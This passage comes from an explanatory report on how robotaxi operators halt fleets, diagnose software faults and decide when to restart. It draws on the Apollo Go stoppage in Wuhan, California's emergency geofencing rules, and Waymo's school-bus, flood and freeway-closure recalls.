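The more detailed explanations are conjecture or have no named source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication problem or a flaw in the system's algorithms triggered a "safe stop". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 presents the lost connection as fact in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) but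 names no source.

A lost connection would fit the recorded message and the number of cars that stopped together. It would also mean that the cars stopped the way a warehouse cart does when its heartbeat signal ends, which is a poor rule for a hundred cars on a city's main roads. Wang's passenger said his car pulled off the main carriageway once the in-car SOS system responded. If so, that car could still drive and might have reached the roadside much earlier. But if a faulty update or a mistaken command caused the stoppage, a better connection would not prevent another, so the lack of an official finding matters to other operators too.

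A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Citing Bloomberg, Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to more cities. One company's stoppage therefore held up its competitors too. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the authorities had lifted the suspension by late July. Apollo Go was carrying passengers again in three Wuhan districts in early August, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

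### Four ways to withdraw the cars

An operator that decides to halt its fleet can choose between several methods.

| Method | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in place | The cars can't safely drive even a short distance | Cars block lanes and strand passengers |
| Finish current trips | The cars still drive well and the problem is developing slowly | Cars stay on the road longest and keep asking for help |
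| Pull over, then return in waves | The cars can still steer and detect their surroundings | The operator needs kerb space, staff and working depots |
| Close an area | The danger is local | Cars already inside have to drive out through it |

The choice between freezing the cars and letting them finish their trips should depend on how dangerous the fault is. Suppose 800 cars each have five miles left to drive, 4,000 miles in total. If an overnight update has made them so bad at detecting pedestrians that they would injure someone every 1,000 miles, finishing the trips would cause about four injuries, and freezing the fleet is probably better even if it blocks the city. But Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in its 2023 recall could happen at most once every 10 million miles. At that rate, the chance of such a collision in the remaining 4,000 miles would be 1 in 2,500, and a hundred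 cars stopped in traffic lanes could easily cause more harm.

Pulling over is a good compromise when the cars can still drive. On the night of the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to the depots in waves. In the staffing example, suppose each of the 800 cars is 20 minutes' drive from its depot and needs help six times on the way. If they all set off together, the 60 staff take 40 minutes to answer the 4,800 requests, and the cars spend about half of that time stopped in traffic. If 400 cars go first while the others stay parked, each wave takes about 23 minutes. The withdrawal takes six minutes longer in total, but the cars do most of their waiting at the kerb.

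This requires working depots. Waymo's facilities lost power in the same outage, which is a good reason to arrange car parks in other districts beforehand.

An operator can close an area to its vehicles while the rest of the fleet keeps running. It can also close a type of road, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway driving.

### California's orders to leave an area

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order driverless cars out of an area. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), calls this order an "emergency geofencing message". A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. The official identifies a place, for instance by address or junction, and states how long cars must stay away. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

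The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the law sets no deadline for the last car to leave. California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed its draft definition after commenters complained that it went beyond the law (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). A company that ignores an order may face permit restrictions or a suspension, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

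Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have an overview of the company's cars and be able to immobilise a car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These options cover both a collision like Cruise's, where the car had to stay still, and a car blocking an ambulance.

During the blackout, the city messaged companies to avoid the area of the 5:32 pm fire that same minute. Under the current law, Waymo would have had to direct its fleet away by 5:34, two minutes before the first fire crew arrived. That could have kept new cars out, but a car already waiting for an answer from remote staff might still have blocked the street. Twenty-one minutes after the message, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo, a delay that the 30-second rule directly addresses.

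The rule covers calls from officials but not requests from cars. If a company meets it by moving staff from answering cars to answering officials, the backlog of requests that stopped the cars will grow. San Francisco therefore wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and regular exercises to test them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings similarly argue for additional permit requirements above a certain fleet size. This seems right, because a company with 800 cars can't send a person to each one as a company with ten could.

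### When no order can reach the cars

A geofencing order, a recall to the depot and advice from remote staff all need a working connection. An earthquake could cut power, the mobile network and some roads at the same time, and would probably leave more people needing an ambulance. Operators can reduce the risk by using several mobile networks and servers in different places, but they also need to decide in advance what a car will do if every connection fails.

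A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require an automated driving system to choose a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails, 凤凰网科技 reports. For most cars that would mean driving on to a suitable place and parking there. Designers could also vary how long each car waits before it starts looking for a place, so that hundreds of cars don't compete for the same kerb space. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Switching off the network during such a drill would test whether the cars can clear the road without help.

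## Finding the fault, correcting it and restarting

After a safe stop, somebody has to decide whether the machine can move again. For a single car, a remote operator may decide in a few minutes. If the stop was caused by a fault in software that thousands of cars share, engineers may need weeks to find and correct it, and the company has to decide what the fleet is allowed to do in the meantime.

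### Getting one car moving again

The decision to restart depends on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list almost 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, and sort them into three groups. The last column of the table below adds what each group implies for a restart.

| Reason for the stop | Examples | What to check before the car drives on |
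|---|---|---|
| Something fails or changes within the operational design domain | Sensor fault, lost radio connection, sudden fog | Whether the part works again or the fog has cleared |
| The car reaches the limits of that domain | A driver doesn't take over at the edge of it | Whether the road ahead is within the limits |
| The designers did not allow for the situation | An unforeseen combination of events | Whether anybody understands what happened |

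European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's self-checks, a person or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, the international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, always requires a person to take part. In Germany, the remote operator checks the manoeuvre the car proposes and must suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that can't move itself.

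A self-check is good at confirming that a camera works again, but it is much less use after a misclassification.

The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it to a safer place using whatever still works. Kröger and Brettin treat a stop in a motorway lane as the most urgent case because the other traffic is so much faster. But moving the car is also risky, because the connection may drop halfway, a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have adjusted to a stationary car may not expect it to move. The operator usually has more time if the car is on the hard shoulder, and may even leave it there after the fault has gone, because rejoining fast traffic can be riskier than staying put.

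The car stays in the lane while the operator works out what is wrong. If a recovery crew is 20 minutes away and the car has a 2% chance of a serious collision before the crew arrives, each minute accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that risk. If the operator takes five minutes to establish that the steering works, the car has already been exposed to a quarter of the risk that moving it immediately could have avoided. The operator also relies mainly on the car's own sensors, and a failed sensor may be the reason the car stopped.

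Kröger and Brettin found no rules for a car that is partly faulty. Their example is a car that has lost its backup power supply. It can still drive, but another failure could disable the brakes or steering. If the remaining supply fails once in 10,000 hours, a 15-minute drive to a garage carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of total power failure, and ten hours of normal work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. An operator might reasonably allow the drive to the garage but not the normal work. Both risks are higher if whatever disabled the first supply, such as heat or water, is also affecting the second. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's manual, and Kröger and Brettin found nothing on how to remove a car whose fault persists.

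They worked through five of the reasons with up to eight specialists, asking a chain of yes-or-no questions about each. Many chains ended with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with part of its system still faulty. The exercise shows what operators may have to decide, but not how often, because the researchers attached no probabilities to the answers. They also warn that an operator may have to choose between staying in an unacceptable place and making an unacceptably risky move. They suggest, as one solution, keeping automated cars off roads where the cars can drive but couldn't stop acceptably.

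These checks are enough when the cause was local, such as fog or a blown fuse, but a car with a software fault can pass all of them and then make the same mistake at the next junction.

### From the stop to a cause

Suppose somebody pressed the warehouse cart's stop button in time, and the operator wants to know why the cart drove at a person. An investigation might go like this.

1. **Preserve the records.** Investigators need the camera images and scanner measurements, the output of each stage, the commands to the motors, and the versions of the software and map. Four one-megapixel cameras taking ten colour images a second produce about 430 gigabytes an hour before compression, so a cart might keep only the last few minutes. The stop should save those minutes automatically, and the computer should keep its power when the motors lose theirs.
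2. **Replay the event.** They feed the recorded measurements into the same software and check that it produces the label "boxes" again. If it doesn't, the cause may lie in the timing or the hardware, for instance a computer that was overloaded at that moment.
3. **Reproduce it in simulation.** A replay can't reveal what would have happened if the cart had braked, because the recorded images come from a cart that kept going. A simulator redraws the scene as the cart moves. Investigators can then change the worker's posture, the light or the cart's speed, one at a time, and find out which changes remove the failure.
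4. **Find the responsible part.** They replace one stage's output with the right answer. If the planner steers clear once it receives the label "person", the wrong label was enough to cause the failure. They then search the training data for similar scenes, and may find hardly any crouching workers.
5. **Change the software.** They might retrain the vision model with more images of crouching people, or change the planner so that it passes every object at a greater distance.
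6. **Test for new failures.** They rerun the original event, then versions of it that the developers did not use in the correction, and finally the situations that the old software handled well.

The fourth step can have more than one right answer. In the cart's case, a correct label would have prevented the collision, but so would a planner that kept the cart a metre away from everything. Retraining the vision model lets the cart keep using narrow aisles, but protects only the people the new model recognises. Keeping a metre away also protects people the model still misclassifies, but it closes some aisles to the cart. The choice depends partly on how much the operator trusts the diagnosis.

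Before changing anything, investigators also need to know how often the failure occurs in the simulator. If the old software hits the simulated worker in 5 of 100 runs, ten runs without a hit after the correction are very weak evidence that it worked, because the old software would also complete ten runs without a hit about 60% of the time.

### Why a learned model may have no faulty line

In conventional software, engineers can sometimes trace a fault to a particular rule. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and once engineers had found that rule, they could change it.

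A learned model does the same kinds of arithmetic whether its answer is right or wrong, and which answer it gives depends on its parameters, of which there may be billions. Suppose the model scores the crouching shape by adding up a thousand contributions, and "boxes" scores 0.02 higher than "person". Reducing any one of several hundred contributions by a little over 0.02 would reverse the result, so it makes little sense to call one of them the error. The parameters behind each contribution also affect the scores of other images, so changing them by hand could cause a mistake somewhere else.

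An end-to-end model is even harder to diagnose because it may not produce a label to correct. Investigators have to vary the images and watch how the path changes.

Several methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, but a plausible picture can be misleading. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained model's parameters with random numbers. Some of the methods still highlighted much the same outlines, even though this had erased everything the model had learned. Changing the suspected feature itself is more reliable. If investigators think the worker's brown jacket led to the answer "boxes", they can recolour the jacket and run the model again.

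Recalls are some of the best public evidence of how well companies find causes. A software recall is a legal notice of a safety defect, which is usually corrected by an update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains unusually clearly why its cars passed stopped school buses. The cars already had a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

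The fault lay in how two parts of the system interacted, as in Cruise's collision with the articulated bus, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo found this fault fairly quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the whole fleet had a correction by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo began sending out the correction in stages on 5 November, the date of its letter assuring Austin's schools that updates were in place. Some of the incidents soon after that letter may therefore have involved cars that did not yet have the correction.

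That explanation can't account for the January incidents in Austin. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, although a car gets a citation only if somebody notices and reports the violation.

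Waymo most likely found a real cause but not the only one. It linked 12 citations to the fault it had diagnosed, while Austin's school district alone counted 19 incidents that autumn. Some of the other incidents may not have led to citations, but even if Waymo diagnosed the 12 cases correctly, the rest could have had a different cause.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026 is a longer test of the same process. The table's dates up to June come from Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later dates come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

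| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee met and restricted freeway driving until it had measures for closures in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the root causes |
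| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo began updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway operations began to resume |
| 29 June | Every driverless car had the update |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo had restricted freeway driving in its other markets too |
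| 19 November | Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The April measures dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could know about in advance. In May, cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are separate faults, because a car could detect the cones correctly and still treat a merging lorry as the greater danger. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026), which might fit either explanation.

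The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made cars slow down whenever they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered one. Slowing down was sensible because it reduces the danger to road workers even if recognition fails again.

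Waymo's filing dates the restart to 25 June, but freeway rides came back gradually from late July, according to the press report *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The dates probably differ because Waymo wrote of resuming "operations", which can include driving without passengers, whereas Sataua wrote of rides. A month of freeway driving before the public returned would be a normal precaution, though Waymo has not publicly confirmed this explanation.

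Either way, the correction had been in use for several months before the recurrences became obvious. If the new recall counts from 1 October because there were no earlier incidents, freeway driving had gone 98 days without one, and a reviewer at the end of September could have concluded that the fault was gone.

One reason is that the incidents come in clusters. The 13 events of April and May fell on only three dates. A closure usually lasts a night or a few days, and several cars may enter it if the software handles its layout badly. The fleet can then go weeks without meeting another like it.

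California acted after three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Sataua dates this to 5 November. The recall papers, as Rivers describes them, list three incidents on 9 November, which may be the same event. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove on to the shoulder. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that incidents had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

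Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents that led to the new recall. It describes the circumstances as unusual, which leaves open whether the June correction was too weak or another fault had the same effect. As of 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy and was instead keeping its driverless cars off freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company continues to test there with a trained specialist in the car.

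Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The correction for this fault had reached the fleet on 6 November, 13 days before the filing, so the date of a recall doesn't reliably show when the cars became safer.

### Restricting the service before the fault is corrected

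An interim restriction limits where or when machines may operate until the fault behind a failure is corrected. It is much quicker than a correction because people only have to understand the conditions in which the fault causes harm, without understanding the fault itself.

Waymo's flood recall is a clear example of restricting vehicles before a final remedy is ready. On 20 April 2026, a car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its cars the same day, at times and in places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. The company decided on the recall four days later. When it filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy for the 3,791 vehicles involved.

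The restriction worked through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Neither depends on a car's decision about whether to enter water, which was the part that had failed. Engineers want a stop circuit to be independent in the same way, and this independence is a good test of any interim restriction. Programming the cars to be more cautious when they detected deep water would have relied on the software that Waymo had just found to be faulty.

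A restriction can also be too narrow. The April freeway measures helped with planned closures, but the cars in May still had to recognise cones. Keeping cars off freeways altogether requires only a map. This rules out more trips, but it works even when nobody has told the company about a closure.

A restriction does not repair the fault, but it is tempting to leave one in place as if it did. In its letter acknowledging the flood recall, NHTSA (2026) marked the remedy as not supplied and required Waymo to file an amended report. A restriction based on weather forecasts will fail whenever a forecast is wrong, or when a burst water main floods a road on a dry day.

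Waymo chose differently with the school buses. It considered its software corrections sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts, Axios reported in December 2025. Suspending service there for the whole day would have meant losing many trips over a fault that appears only near school buses. But Waymo could have kept its cars off bus routes for an hour or two each morning and afternoon until an outside check confirmed that the correction worked. Given the incidents that followed in January, that would have been worth the lost trips.

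### Restarting too early and too late

Restarting too early exposes people to a known fault, but waiting too long can also lead to injuries, because people will make many of the same trips in human-driven cars. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on city streets. If Waymo stopped its entire service for a week, and people drove all of the 4 million miles its cars would have covered, there would be about 12 more injury crashes. This is a strong reason to restrict only the dangerous part of a service when the fault allows it.

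A freeway restriction is harder to judge. If one-eighth of Waymo's miles, or 500,000 a week, were on freeways, and its advantage in serious crashes were the same there as on city streets, running the freeway service would prevent about one crash with serious or fatal injuries every ten weeks.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a new correction doesn't work. Between 1 October and 9 November there were 11 incidents, or about two a week. None led to a collision, but with only 11 cases the chance of one could still be as high as 24%:

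(1 − *p*)¹¹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.24.

Restarting could therefore cause up to

2 × 0.3 × 0.24 ≈ 0.14 collisions a week,

or one every seven weeks. If the chance of a collision is really 1 in 200, the figure falls to one in about six years. The available evidence is compatible with both, so the comparison of harms alone can't decide the matter.

The case for waiting is stronger than this estimate suggests. The freeway service probably brings much less benefit than estimated, because most passengers don't need to switch to a human driver without it. The same robotaxi can take them by city streets, where its safety record is well established and the main drawback is a longer trip. Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't cover freeways, so its safety advantage there is also less certain. In addition, the people in danger are largely road workers, who get nothing in return for the risk.

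One serious injury from a known fault could take a company's cars off city streets as well, just as Cruise lost all its driverless permits in California after one collision. The company would then lose far more safe miles than it had gained by restarting a few weeks early.

If the warehouse cart is switched off, workers may move 500-kilogram loads with a forklift truck, which can also crush somebody. So running the cart at 0.5 metres per second may be safer than leaving it off or returning it to full speed.

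### What evidence should come before a restart

The incidents above suggest that a company should, at a minimum, be able to show that it can produce the failure on demand with the old software and prevent it with the new. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the correction works or the triggering situation just hasn't come up again. For the May incidents, Waymo would need to reproduce its two suspected causes separately, because removing one could hide the other.

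The number of tests should depend on how often the old version failed. Suppose the old software entered 1 in 50 of the freeway closures it met. If nothing had changed, the chance of passing 60 closures without a mistake would be

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30,

so a clean record over 60 closures could easily be luck. It takes about 150 clean closures to say with 95% confidence that the new version fails less often than the old one. Showing that it fails at most a tenth as often takes about 1,500.

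Those have to be 150 different closures, because engineers learn little more from a hundred cars passing the same cones on the same night than from the first few. If test cars with specialists on board meet ten new closures a night, 150 takes about two weeks, but 1,500 takes five months. Most of the 1,500 would have to come from simulation and closed test tracks, where engineers can vary the spacing of the cones, the signs, the lighting and the surrounding traffic. They should keep some of these layouts out of both the training data and the design of the correction. Otherwise, good results may only mean that the model has learned those particular layouts.

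The new software also has to handle everything the old software did. A car that responds more strongly to cones may brake hard for a single cone that has fallen off a lorry and be hit from behind. Engineers can run both versions through the same recorded and simulated situations and look at every case where the outcome changed. An unchanged average can hide new failures, as it did in the household robot tests.

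If the update changes speeds, braking or sensor settings, the company also needs to repeat the tests of the stop itself.

Even then it is better to bring the machines back in stages. Suppose an update has introduced a dangerous mistake that happens once in 100,000 miles. If 800 cars each drive 200 miles a day, it would happen more than once a day. With only 20 cars, it would happen about once every 25 days, so far fewer people would be at risk before anybody noticed. But the mistake also takes longer to show up in a small group. The chance of seeing it in the first week is only 24%, and by the 3/*n* rule the 20 cars would need 75 days without a failure to rule it out at that rate. With 100 cars it would take 15 days. A company that moves from 20 cars to 800 after one week without a failure has limited the harm from frequent mistakes but still knows little about rare ones.

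Who judges this evidence matters too. Waymo's own committees decided when freeway driving could resume after April and again in June. California's order requires the company to satisfy the state that its corrections work, including around construction zones and emergency vehicles. An outside decision is useful because the company loses money each week it is restricted, which inclines it to overrate weak evidence. To judge the corrections, a regulator needs the test results, the number of different closures they cover and the cases that went wrong, as well as the total miles driven.

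Finally, the company should decide before the restart which events will make it suspend service again. A written limit makes it harder for staff to explain away each new incident as unusual, especially when nobody has been hurt. Waymo's cars were still using freeways on 9 November, after eight incidents in closed lanes since the start of October. A rule that suspended driverless freeway service after the second incident would have prevented the three that day.
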